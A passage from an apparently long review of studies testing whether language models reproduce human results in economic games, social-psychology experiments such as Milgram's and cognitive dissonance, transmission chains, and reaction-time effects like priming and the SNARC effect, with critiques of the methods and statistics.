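In the usual version, most models thought further ahead than people, but some of the estimates are very imprecise. In the first column, the 95 percent interval runs from 0 to 4.23 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0 to 1.09 for people.

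Thinking further ahead does not always help, because a player who overestimates how rational the others are guesses too low. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) ran the contest with five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models overestimated how rational people are, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*.

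With only two players, the lower guess always wins, because two thirds of the average is below the midpoint between the two guesses and so closer to the lower one. A guess of 0 therefore can't lose. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) points out that many people miss this, and all five models that Alekseenko and colleagues tested missed it too. In Kader and Lee's experiment, o1-preview almost always played this version perfectly, but the other two reasoning models did not.

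Some studies find that models think further ahead than people, but *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025) puts its models between levels 0 and 1, below the usual human results. Their guesses moved towards the equilibrium over repeated rounds, as people's do. In *Heuristic Reasoning in AI* (2024), Mukherjee and Chang made the calculations in a version of the contest increasingly demanding. The models worked through the steps while the load was manageable, then switched abruptly to simple heuristics.

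### Reasoning, memory or a favourite number?

A model that picks 17 in the 11–20 game may have reasoned three steps ahead. It may also have learned from Arad and Rubinstein's article that 17 was the most common answer, or favour numbers ending in 7, as many models do when asked for a random number. Answers of 33, 22 and 0 in the beauty contest are similarly ambiguous, since they are the standard answers in discussions of the game.

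Gao and colleagues tested whether models had memorised the instructions for both games by asking them to recite these, 100 times each. The models were right 75 to 100 percent of the time for the beauty contest but almost never for the 11–20 game. This makes memorisation a more serious concern for the beauty contest, but a model that can't recite a game's rules may still recognise them. Models trained since then may also have read the newer studies of the 11–20 game, including Gao and colleagues' own.

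A better control is to change the rules so that the remembered answer is no longer the best one. Kader and Lee's four-thirds version of the beauty contest comes close. Each step of reasoning now raises the guess, from 50 to 66.7, 88.9 and finally 100, the new equilibrium. Reaching it takes fewer steps than in the usual version, yet every model's estimated number of steps fell below 1. Kader and Lee suggest that the models had mostly learned from versions in which the numbers go down. The human estimate did not fall, which supports this explanation, but it was already 0 in the usual version.

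In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) changed the 11–20 game more thoroughly. Players ask for a number from 50 to 70 and earn a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly two less than the opponent, but only 8 for asking for one less. The successive levels are therefore 70, 68, 66 and so on, and the familiar strategy of going one lower is a mistake. In a second version with five players, the levels are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18 and 15. The answer 17 is therefore at level 1 instead of level 3, as in the original game, and subtracting three each time stops working after 11.

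Zhang and Sarkar told four models how far ahead their opponent thinks, called its level, and checked whether each model found the best reply. In the 50–70 game, Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were right in 88 to 91 percent of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in only 49 percent, but within one level in 99 percent. Its individual steps were correct, but it tended to stop one step too early. In the five-player game, the four models were right in 41 to 87 percent of trials. Neither a remembered answer nor a favourite number can explain these results, since the correct answer changed with the opponent's level. The experiment shows that the models can follow the reasoning when told the opponent's level, but it doesn't show how far ahead they think without this help, or whether they play like people.

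Changing the payoffs but keeping the same numbers helps test whether players have favourite numbers. In one of Arad and Rubinstein's variants, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other asks for 11. In another, every request below 20 guarantees the same 17 shekels. The share of students choosing 17 fell from 32 percent in the original game to 10 percent in the first variant and 9 percent in the second, while the share choosing 19 rose from 12 percent to 47 and 40 percent. A liking for 17 can't explain such a large change, so most of the students who chose it in the original game were probably responding to the rules. GPT-4 asked for 19 every time in all three versions, which could reflect either one step of reasoning or a fixed habit of choosing 19.

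In Manning and Horton's basic 1–10 game, GPT-4o mostly chose 9, although it nearly always answers 7 when asked for a random number in that range, so its usual favourite didn't decide its choice in the game. However, shifting the range from 11–20 to 1–10 leaves the last digits unchanged, so a habit of choosing numbers ending in 9 or the second-highest number would produce the same choice as one step of reasoning. In the 1–7 game, the second-highest number no longer ends in 9, and GPT-4o spread its choices over several numbers instead of settling on 6. People most often chose 8 in the basic 1–10 game and 5 in the 1–7 game, both two below the highest number.

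Other researchers have disguised the beauty contest to make it harder to recognise. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) obscures the wording of the instructions. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) presents the game as a forecast of stock-market sentiment or of ratings for a streaming show. Disguising the game could reduce the influence of memory, but not of number preferences, because the players still choose from a range of numbers.

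Replacing the numbers with labels would address that problem. In the 11–20 game, for example, each letter from A to J could stand for a different sum of money. The assignment would have to change from trial to trial, because models have favourite letters too. A simpler control would be to ask the same model for any number from 11 to 20, without mentioning a game, and compare the distribution of its answers with the distribution from the game. None of these studies reports either control for the 11–20 game.

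## Obedience, self-justification and retold stories

Unlike economic games, many classic experiments in social psychology have no highest-paying choice for participants to work out. They test whether people follow cruel orders, come to believe a position they have just argued for, or change a story as they pass it on. Psychologists explain the results by deference to authority, discomfort at contradicting oneself, and the limits of attention and memory, but a language model can produce the same pattern of answers without any of these.

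### A simulated Milgram experiment

In an experiment published in 1963, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told participants that they were helping with a study of memory and learning at Yale. Each participant was told to give a "learner" in another room an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up through 30 switches from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. If the participant hesitated, the experimenter responded with up to four set replies, the last of which was "you have no other choice, you must go on". Of the 40 participants, 26 (65 percent) continued to the last switch.

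Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, turned the experiment into a story written jointly by a computer program and a version of GPT-3. To get many participants out of one model, they gave each a title and a surname, such as Ms. Wagner. Two titles and 500 surnames, 100 from each of five racial groups in US census data, made a pool of 1,000 names. They ran 100 simulations, each of which repeated the same steps at every voltage:

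1. The program describes the voltage and what the learner does, then starts a new line with the participant's name.
2. GPT-3 continues the line, and the program takes the first sentence as the participant's action.
3. GPT-3 answers two either-or questions about that sentence: did the participant end the experiment, and did the participant give the shock?
4. If the participant refused the shock without quitting, the program adds the experimenter's next set reply and repeats the level.

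In 75 of the 100 simulations, the participant obeyed to the end. That is 10 percentage points more than in Milgram's experiment, but with samples this small the difference could easily be chance. Of the 25 simulated participants who quit, 23 did so after the 300-volt level, when the learner stops answering. Refusals in Milgram's experiment also jumped at that point. If the model had made participants quit at random, the total could have been the same, but the refusals would not have clustered there.

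GPT-3 was almost certainly trained on accounts of Milgram's experiment and could have been copying them, so Aher and colleagues invented a new scenario. The participant is supposedly helping to find out which voices keep a sleepy driver alert. Whenever the driver drives dangerously, the participant presses a button that briefly submerges her in water. After the 20th submersion she pulls over and honks her horn, and after two more she goes silent. Again, 75 of 100 participants obeyed to the end, and refusals peaked at these two points. The new scenario makes word-for-word copying unlikely, but its plot is still Milgram's, as the researchers acknowledge. There are also no human results to compare it with.

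The printed records read like fiction. At 345 volts, the learner's "screams of pain" disturb one participant, Mr. Lopez, just after the program has described the learner as silent. At 405 volts he gives one last shock and runs out of the room. The simulation still went on to 420 volts, so his official breaking point depended on how GPT-3 classified a sentence. In the driver scenario, a Mr. Tran "breaks character" and objects that the procedure seems cruel.

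GPT-3 predicted how a story about a participant would continue. Nobody ordered GPT-3 itself to hurt anyone, so the experiment tests how well it predicts human obedience, not whether it defers to authority.

### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

The next experiment, in which the model answered for itself, comes from research on cognitive dissonance, a theory that Leon Festinger published in 1957. According to the theory, people feel discomfort when their actions conflict with their attitudes, and they often relieve it by changing the attitude. Psychologists test this by asking people to write an essay for a position they oppose and then measuring their opinion, which tends to move towards the view they argued for.

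Choice matters because a person ordered to write the essay can explain it by the order, while one who volunteered has to explain why they argued for something they don't believe. The theory therefore predicts little attitude change unless people feel they had a choice. Experimenters create this feeling by telling participants that they are free to choose a side, but that one side would be more helpful.

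Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, repeated this procedure with GPT-4o. In each of 900 conversations, the model wrote an essay supporting Vladimir Putin, an essay opposing him or a control essay about the normal distribution. In half of the conversations, the researchers told GPT-4o it could "freely choose" which kind of essay to write, but mentioned that they already had more of one kind. In the other half, they told it which kind to write. They then told it to ignore the essay and give its true view of Putin on four seven-point scales.

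The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations from the overall mean, with higher numbers more favourable to Putin:

| Essay | No choice | "Free" choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Control | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |
| Gap between for and against | 1.759 | 2.322 |
| The same gap as Cohen's d | 3.229 | 4.179 |

Offering a choice widened the gap by about a third. This was surprising because the researchers had predicted that the choice wouldn't affect a machine. But three quarters of the gap appeared even without a choice, a condition in which people usually change their opinions little. Lehr and colleagues suggest that much of this may be a "context window effect", in which a favourable essay earlier in the text makes favourable ratings more likely. They argue that this effect can't explain why the choice made a difference. Better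 essays don't explain it either, because the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for another model's ratings of the essays (Claude 3.5).

Lehr and colleagues also describe the effects as far larger than in people, but the comparison is misleading. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread within each group. Repeated answers from one model often vary less than answers from different people, which makes d larger for the same change of opinion. The raw changes are easier to interpret, and they are large for a seven-point scale. According to Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing the positive essay than after choosing the negative one, and his impact on Russia 2 points higher. Harvard also reports that the result held for essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

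The strongest published criticism is by Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They repeated the first and smaller of Lehr and colleagues' two studies, which didn't compare choice with no choice, and varied who wrote the essay. GPT-4o's ratings moved towards the essay's position even when the user had supplied the essay. Dissonance can't explain this, because a person has no need to justify an essay that someone else wrote.

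This explains the basic shift but not the extra effect of choice, which the new experiments did not test. On choice, Cummins and colleagues argue more generally that a model's output always depends on its context, and that small, arbitrary changes of wording can alter its answers a great deal. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, the original team (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) reject the charge that they treated GPT-4o as a person and present new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence.

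A more direct test of the choice effect would keep the essay fixed and vary only the request before it. The two requests in the original study differ in more than choice, because one explains what would help the researchers and the other is a blunt demand. Testing requests that differ in tone but don't mention choice would show whether GPT-4o responds to choice in particular.

The pattern also fits dissonance theory imperfectly. Relative to the control essays, choice increased the shift in favour of Putin by 0.29 and the shift against him by 0.27. But unless GPT-4o started out neutral, one of the two essays agreed with its earlier view, so there was no conflict to resolve. Self-perception theory, a rival account, avoids this problem because it holds that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, with no discomfort involved. Lehr and colleagues don't claim that GPT-4o feels discomfort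 or is conscious, but they conclude that it has "some functional analog to the human sense of self". Sensitivity to the wording of a request is far too little evidence for that conclusion.

### Stories passed from model to model

In a transmission chain, a laboratory version of the telephone game, one person reads a story and retells it, the next person retells that version, and so on. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such research, reports that people pass on negative details better than positive ones, social details better than non-social ones, and details that fit stereotypes better than those that don't.

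Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, took the texts from five of these studies and gave them to the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. The prompt asked for a shorter version and allowed it to leave things out. They fed each summary back in with the same prompt, for three steps, and ran five chains per study. In each case ChatGPT kept more of the details that people also tend to keep:

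| Details that ChatGPT favoured | Example | Advantage in share retained |
|---|---|---|
| Fit gender stereotypes | A wife cooks for a dinner party | 6 points |
| Negative, compared with positive | A passenger sits next to a man with a nasty cold | 12 points |
| Social, compared with non-social | A student has an affair with a professor | 32 points |
| Threats, compared with other product information | A shoe strap can cause sprained ankles | 52 points |
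| Negative, social or biologically strange | Hairs turn into spiders | 8 points |

ChatGPT also tended to interpret ambiguous details negatively. When a man in the story "takes" an old woman's bag, he could be helping or robbing her. Like people, ChatGPT mostly chose the negative interpretation in its summaries.

These preferences are not necessarily errors. In an interview with Dolan (2023), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT exhibits a surprisingly human-like transmission chain bias*, Acerbi says that a climbing adviser, for example, ought to stress a storm forecast. Likewise, the sprained ankle in the test material appeared in a report meant to help a friend decide whether to buy the shoes, so any good summary would mention it. An affair with a professor also matters more to a plot than the weather. Most of the experiments used a single text, which makes it hard to separate a preference for a type of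 detail from the importance of the particular details in that text.

Psychologists attribute people's choices to what they notice, remember and decide to pass on, and often suggest that evolution favoured attention to threats and gossip. This explanation doesn't transfer easily to ChatGPT, which had the whole story in its context and could not forget any of it. Acerbi and Stubbersfield therefore attribute its preferences to training text in which people had already favoured such content, though they did not test this.

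Two differences in the results support the idea of separate mechanisms. People at first retained more of the details that contradicted stereotypes and favored stereotypical details only later in the chain, whereas ChatGPT favored stereotypical details from the first summary. ChatGPT also retained gossip better than other social information, while people retained both equally well.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield did not test other prompts, and later work suggests that the prompt matters. In *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (2024), a chain of 15 model agents paraphrased stories and tended to make them longer, whereas people shorten them. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined a 15-agent chain that had seemed to preserve information well. The agents had instructions to be "as accurate as possible" in substance, and the accuracy disappeared when the researchers removed that request.

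A study using longer chains and a newer model found a different result for emotion. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through 100 steps of Gemini 3.0 Flash, instructing it to share the important parts. About 9 of the 26 marked details in a news article survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. Names and places survived better than quotations and expressions of doubt. Emotional language faded, especially morally charged negative emotion, although emotional content usually has an advantage when people spread information.

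This doesn't directly contradict the 2023 result, because a summary can keep a bad event and drop the outrage about it. The model, texts and instructions also differed. Still, a preference for negative content in one early chatbot doesn't show how later models handle emotion. People who read the final versions found them more credible and polished, but remembered fewer facts.

### Classic experiments as tuning tools

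Some researchers now use such experiments to set a model's behaviour as well as to study it. *CoBRA* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2025), a toolkit accepted for the 2026 CHI conference on human–computer interaction, uses eight classic experiments to measure four biases in simulated people: deference to authority, following the crowd, favouring evidence for one's own beliefs, and sensitivity to how a question frames the outcomes. A researcher chooses a level of bias, such as 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4. The toolkit then measures the simulated person's bias and adjusts the prompt, the network's internal activity or the model's weights until the bias reaches that level.

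The usual alternative is to describe a character and hope that the model behaves accordingly. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving four models the role of a pharmacy shopkeeper, the role of an economics professor or no role. Earlier research suggested that economists should be less sensitive to framing. Only GPT-4o Mini behaved as expected, and DeepSeek-V3 was more sensitive as an economist than as a shopkeeper.

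However, the test measures less than the problem it adapts, Kahneman and Tversky's "Asian disease" problem, which poses their questions about gains and losses with lives instead of money. In the example that Liu and colleagues print, a disease threatens 600 people, and the agent chooses between a programme that saves 200 and one in which 400 die. Both programmes have the same outcome, and neither involves a gamble. Choosing the first shows a preference for positive wording, but not the human switch between caution and risk-taking.

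As with Manning and Horton's mixes of simulated players, a good fit to the experiments used for tuning proves little. Liu and colleagues also tried the setting in a new simulation of emotional contagion, in which agents read negative posts. Agents with a stronger tendency to follow the crowd picked up more of the negative mood. The researchers define bias purely by behaviour and say that a matching score doesn't imply a human bias inside the model.

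In *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, the same three researchers and several colleagues turn published studies into reusable programs that run the same procedure with different simulated participants. One setting lets a researcher ask a question without adding it or the answer to what the participant sees later, so that one measurement doesn't influence the next. The participant still sees everything that came before the question, so this setting alone would not have kept GPT-4o's essays from influencing its ratings of Putin.

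## Reaction-time effects carried over to GPT-3

Adults asked to pick the larger of two digits are almost always right, but they take slightly longer for 8 and 9 than for 1 and 9. Psychologists use small delays like this to find out which judgements are harder, even when every answer is correct. In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) tested text-davinci-003, a tuned version of GPT-3, for five patterns known from research on people. They found four (priming, the distance effect, the SNARC effect and size congruity) but not anchoring. Most of these are cognitive effects rather than biases, because answering correctly but slowly is not an error.

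### From reaction time to confidence

A language model's response time depends on the length of the prompt, whatever the prompt is about, so it is useless as a measure of difficulty. Shaki and colleagues measured confidence instead. This is the probability that GPT-3 gave to the correct answer, divided by the total for all the relevant answers. For a yes-or-no question where "yes" is correct,

confidence = P("yes") / [P("yes") + P("no")]

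If "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "no" has 0.20, with the rest going to other words, the confidence is 0.75. The researchers took the probabilities directly from GPT-3's five most probable next tokens, so the temperature made no difference.

They had to find substitutes for other parts of the laboratory experiments too:

| In the laboratory | In the text version |
|---|---|
| Reaction time | Probability of the correct answer among the relevant ones |
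| Blurred words | Spaces between the letters |
| Large and small print | Capital and lower-case letters |
| Left and right hands | The words "left" and "right" |
| Many participants | Many formats of the same prompt |

Shaki and colleagues compare confidence to the error rate, which psychologists usually record along with reaction time. In people, error rate and reaction time are often correlated. Franklin, Jonides and Smith (2009), in *Processing of order information for numbers and months*, found a correlation of 0.82 in a task about the order of numbers. But GPT-3 runs the same layers of calculation for easy and hard questions. Lower confidence can therefore show that a question is harder for the model, but not that the model needs more steps to answer it.

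The spaces were meant to make the questions harder, because GPT-3 was often almost certain of the right answer and no difference between conditions could show. But spacing also changes the task. The model receives separate letters instead of a familiar token and has to put the word together, which is closer to spelling than to reading a blurred word.

### Priming

People recognise a word faster when it follows a related word. Shaki and colleagues took 300 target words from a database of word associations and preceded each one with either an associated word or an unrelated one. With "doctor" and "nurse", the "sentence" format would state that "doctor" is a word, then ask whether the letter sequence "n u r s e", with 5, 10 or 15 spaces between letters, can form a word. The "question" format gave the first word as the answer to a request for an arbitrary word. The "simple" format gave only the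 first word, followed by a full stop.

The table shows the average confidence, with ranges covering words of four, five and six letters:

| Format | After an unrelated word | After an associated word |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.56–0.66 | 0.76–0.81 |
| Question | 0.78–0.81 | 0.85 |
| Simple | 0.78–0.79 | 0.74–0.78 |

The simple format produced no priming, and for four-letter words the associated word even lowered confidence, from 0.79 to 0.74. This is awkward because the simple format is the closest to the usual experiment, in which one word appears and then another. Shaki and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 gives the first word more weight when the prompt makes it look relevant to the question.

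The sentence format may also have worked mainly by making unrelated words hinder the response. Compared with the simple format, it raised confidence after an associated word by only 2 to 5 points, but lowered it after an unrelated word by 12 to 23. This comparison is rough because the analysis didn't include exactly the same words for each format.

To check that GPT-3 understood the question, the researchers also showed it 100 strings of consonants, which it rejected with a confidence above 0.99. But strings of consonants are easy to reject, and a misspelling such as "nurze" after "doctor" would have better tested whether the first word helps GPT-3 recognise the second or just makes it more likely to answer "yes".

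### The distance effect

The distance effect is people's tendency to compare two numbers faster when the numbers are further apart. The usual explanation is that people place numbers on a "mental number line", where nearby points are harder to tell apart.

GPT-3's answers were too certain when the researchers asked directly which number was larger. They therefore stated, for example, that x is two and y is nine, and then asked whether x is less than y. They tested every pair of number words from one to nine in 120 versions. They also tested tens, hundreds and animal sizes, with questions such as whether an ant is smaller than a cow.

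Confidence generally rose with distance for both numbers and animals, but the effect was small. The published test statistics imply that distance accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in confidence for the numbers one to nine and about 4 percent for a set of seven animals.

Distance made no difference for letters of the alphabet. The effect reversed for months, and GPT-3 was more certain about the order of neighbouring months than of distant ones. Shaki and colleagues conclude that the distance effect applies to comparisons of size but not of order.

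People show a similar split. Turconi, Campbell and Seron asked people either which of two numbers was larger or whether the pair was in ascending order. The first question produced the normal distance effect, but the second reversed it for consecutive ascending pairs, such as 2 and 3. Franklin and colleagues found that when a sequence of three months crossed into a new year, people took longer to confirm its order if the months were further apart, but distance didn't matter within one calendar year. The months in GPT-3's test all fell between January and September, so its reversed effect doesn't quite match this result.

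Familiarity may explain the reversal in people. Devlin, Moeller and colleagues (2025), in *The presence of the reverse distance effect depends on the familiarity*, asked people whether sequences of three digits were in order. When the consecutive sequences were much more familiar than the others (1–2–3 versus 1–4–7, for example), people took 939 milliseconds to judge the consecutive ones and 1,353 to judge the others. When both kinds were about equally familiar, people took 1,097 milliseconds for the consecutive ones and 1,068 for the others. The same explanation could apply to GPT-3, since neighbouring months presumably appear together in text more often than distant ones.

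### The SNARC effect

The SNARC (spatial–numerical association of response codes) effect is the tendency of people in Western cultures to associate small numbers with the left and large numbers with the right. *Spatial Presentations, but Not Response Formats Influence Spatial-Numerical Associations in Adults* explains that people judging whether a digit is above or below 5 respond faster to 2 with the left hand and to 8 with the right. A vertical version of the effect links small numbers with down and large ones with up.

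In the simplest version for GPT-3, the prompt set X equal to 5 and told the model to answer "left" for a number smaller than X and "right" for a larger one, or the other way round. Then it gave a number word, usually with spaces between the letters. Other versions asked whether the number was odd or even. The table compares prompts that matched the human association (small with left or down) with prompts that went against it:

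| Task | Left/right: against | Left/right: matching | Down/up: against | Down/up: matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller or larger than 5 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| The same, answering with symbols shared with spatial words | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Odd or even | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Odd or even, with a question about size before the number | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| Odd or even, with size to report afterwards | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

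In the plain odd-or-even task, GPT-3 did better when the answers went against the human association. People do show the effect in this task, even though size is irrelevant to the question, which is why psychologists typically use it. Shaki and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 shows the effect only when size is relevant, and note that some experiments on people have found the same.

The largest effect, in the fourth row, has a simpler explanation. Average confidence below 0.5 means that GPT-3 leaned towards the wrong answer. In the prompt, the question of whether the number was greater than five came just before the number itself, so GPT-3 may have answered that question instead of the one about odd and even. "Right" can also mean "correct", which makes it a natural reply to the size question when the number is large. That double meaning can't be the whole explanation, because "up" and "down"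 gave a similar result.

In *The Effect of Verbal Task Instruction on Spatial-Numerical Associations of Response Codes*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested people with the Chinese words for "left" and "right". They found that the SNARC effect depended mainly on the words, so using words instead of hands is less of a problem than it might seem.

### Size congruity

People are quicker to say which of two animals is larger when the larger animal's name is in larger print. Shaki and colleagues tested GPT-3 for a similar effect by writing one name in capitals and asking, for example, whether a COW is bigger than an ant. In all seven experiments with animals, GPT-3's confidence was 2 to 7 points higher when the larger animal's name was in capitals.

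With numbers, the result depended on the wording. When the question used "smaller" and "larger", confidence rose from 0.79 to 0.83 if the larger number was in capitals. When it used "less" and "greater", confidence fell from 0.88 to 0.82. The first result may depend on the double meaning of "larger", which can describe print as well as quantity. "Greater" normally can't describe print, but this wouldn't explain why confidence fell with that wording.

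### Anchoring

In the anchoring effect, people's estimates shift towards an irrelevant number. GPT-3 could already answer the usual questions, such as how many countries there are in Africa, so Shaki and colleagues had it estimate the length of random strings of 40 to 60 symbols. In the prompt, which was a few lines of Python code, they first set a variable to a low number (10 to 29) or a high one (71 to 90), then asked for the length of the string. In two other versions, the anchor was another string with its correct length.

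| Anchor | Average estimate after low anchors | Average estimate after high anchors |
|---|---|---|
| One number | 41.5 | 41.3 |
| Two numbers | 41.1 | 39.9 |
| One string with its length | 45.8 | 42.0 |
| Two strings with their lengths | 48.9 | 46.3 |

Anchoring would make the estimates in the last column higher, but they are all slightly lower. The difference is statistically significant in every row except the first.

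The experiment is a weak test of anchoring. Experimenters usually ask people first whether the true value is above or below the anchor, which makes them consider it as a possible answer. An anchor in a code variable is easy to ignore. The strings shown with their lengths are also relevant to the task, because they are worked examples of it, and a target may look longer next to a short example. An earlier study that Shaki and colleagues cite did report anchoring.

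### Thousands of observations from a few dozen items

The significance tests count every version of a prompt as a separate observation. The nine number words make 36 pairs with 120 versions each, so the test of the distance effect has 4,320 observations. But only one pair, one and nine, has the maximum distance of 8. If this pair is easy for a reason other than distance, all 120 versions will be easier too. The SNARC tests use seven or eight number words each, and the largest animal test, with 8,158 degrees of freedom, uses 17 pairs.

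How much this matters depends on how similar the results are across versions. If each pair has m versions and the correlation between them is ρ, then n observations are worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, chosen here only as an illustration, the 4,320 observations would be worth about 71.

The other tests are harder to correct this way, because each word or pair appears in both conditions, which cancels out some of the differences between items. The published degrees of freedom show that the researchers didn't use this pairing. A better analysis would calculate one average difference per item and check how consistently they point the same way. The priming results may well hold up, since they rest on 79 to 95 words per experiment and the differences in the sentence format are large. The result for four-letter animals rests on only five pairs. Even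 if all five pointed in the expected direction, there would be a 1 in 32 probability of that happening by chance.

For priming and size congruity, Shaki and colleagues also left out items where confidence was above 0.99 in both conditions or below 0.6 in both. They applied a similar rule to the SNARC data. The rule treats both conditions alike, so it shouldn't create an effect in one direction, but it makes the average effect look larger by removing items where GPT-3's confidence was too high in both conditions to show much difference. It removed ten of the 15 pairs formed from six four-letter animals.

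### Imitated or reinvented?

Shaki and colleagues ask whether GPT-3 learned these effects from people or developed them independently. Its training data probably included papers about the effects. But to reproduce the effects from those papers, GPT-3 would have had to convert findings about people's reaction times into higher probabilities for certain answers, in prompts unlike anything in the papers. The researchers consider this absurd, and it does seem unlikely, but GPT-3 could also have picked up the effects less directly, from which words tend to appear together in text.

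Learning to predict text is enough to explain priming. Associated words often appear together, so a program trained this way should handle "nurse" better after "doctor". Shaki and colleagues offer this explanation themselves and see no reason to think that GPT-3 imitated people.

The researchers argue that word frequencies should produce the opposite of the distance effect. People probably compare neighbouring numbers in writing more often than distant ones, which should make neighbours easier for GPT-3, although the researchers did not count such comparisons. Similarity between the tokens for whole words can't be the only cause either, because the effect remained when spaces split the animals' names into letters. They therefore attribute the effect to a kind of mental number line in GPT-3.

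But word statistics could also produce a number line. The words "eight" and "nine" probably occur in more similar sentences than "one" and "nine" do. A model that learns from those sentences may represent eight and nine similarly and so distinguish them less easily, regardless of how often people compare the two numbers.

The SNARC effect is more puzzling. Some psychologists attribute it to differences between the two halves of the brain or to reading direction, but GPT-3 has no brain halves and doesn't see text laid out on a page. Shaki and colleagues mention another possibility, a chain of associations that links small with bad and left, and large with good and right. Word order might also contribute, since English speakers say "left and right" and count upwards, so "left" and small numbers both tend to come first. One could test this by comparing models trained mostly on languages with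 different word-order habits.

The researchers also find it hard to see how training data could contain the size congruity effect. One possibility is that writers use capitals for emphasis, and perhaps write "HUGE" more often than "TINY". A model could then learn to associate capitals with large things even if nobody had imitated reaction times in the training data.

Networks trained on images give the best evidence that a distance effect can arise without human text. *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts in Humans* (2025) reports distance and ratio effects in the internal representations of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. The ratio effect means that two numbers are easier to compare when the larger is a greater multiple of the smaller. An earlier study found both effects in another image-recognition network, VGG19. GPT-3 could still have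 learned the distance effect from text.

### Number lines inside other models

Most later work on the distance effect looks at how models represent numbers internally. A model represents each token as a long list of values, and researchers can calculate how similar two lists are. In *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023) compared the representations of the numbers 1 to 9 in six older models, including BERT and GPT-2. They assumed that numbers with more similar representations would take longer to tell apart.

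They also looked for the size effect, in which people compare 1 and 2 faster than 8 and 9 although both pairs are one apart. A logarithmic number line would explain this, because the gap between two numbers a and b is then

|ln(a) − ln(b)|

which is 0.69 for 1 and 2 but only 0.12 for 8 and 9.

Similarity fell with distance almost in a straight line, and the line accounted for 95 percent of the variation on average. The fit was 79 percent for the ratio effect and 65 percent for the size effect (84 percent when the numbers were digits instead of words). The 95 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds because Shah and colleagues averaged all pairs with the same distance before fitting the line, which left eight points and hid the differences between pairs.

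Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, found the distance and ratio effects again in newer models, including Qwen2.5-Math. In that model, the size effect appeared when the sentence was about a larger number but not when it was about a smaller one. The model also represented odd and even almost independently of size. If GPT-3 did the same, this could help explain why the plain odd-or-even task produced no SNARC effect.

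With larger numbers, similarity between the digits also affects how similar language models rate two numbers. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. Logarithmic distance alone explained 61 percent of the variation in the ratings. The number of digits that must be changed, inserted or deleted to turn one number into the other explained 21 percent alone. By this measure, 331 is closer to 231 than to 357, although it differs from 231 by 100 and from 357 by only 26. Together, the two measures explained 73 percent. When the prompt specified that the numbers were integers, the digits influenced the ratings less but still had an effect.

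### Does the number line affect the answers?

A model's internal number line doesn't necessarily affect its answers. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) examined the number lines and answers of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The internal distances between numbers were close to logarithmic in both models. The models then had to compare quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight".

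Llama was right 75 percent of the time when the larger quantity was 5 percent greater and 89 percent of the time when it was three times as large. Cacioli used such results to estimate the relative difference each model needs to tell two quantities apart. The estimate for Llama was 20 percent, within the human range of 10 to 25 percent, although the margin of error ran from 4 to 36 percent. The estimate for Mistral was 53 percent, and the absolute difference between the quantities predicted its answers better than their ratio did. Qwen2.5-7B, which Cacioli added later, had an estimate of 18 percent, with an even wider margin of error than Llama's.

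Llama and Mistral also represented durations and physical distances logarithmically, but compared them no better than chance. The mixed units may have been the problem, since the models might have had to compare a year with 200 days.

Cacioli also changed the models' internal activity along the direction that represented size. In an early layer of Llama, this shifted the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as changes in random directions. But in a later layer, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, it had hardly more effect than a random change.

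The study also gives some support to the word-statistics explanation. In 500,000 web documents, the frequency of a number n was roughly proportional to 1/n^0.77. According to efficient coding theory, a system that adapts to such frequencies should represent the more common small numbers more precisely, on a roughly logarithmic scale. The base version of Llama had the same internal pattern, so instruction tuning did not create it. But Cacioli didn't train models on text with different number frequencies, which would be the direct test.

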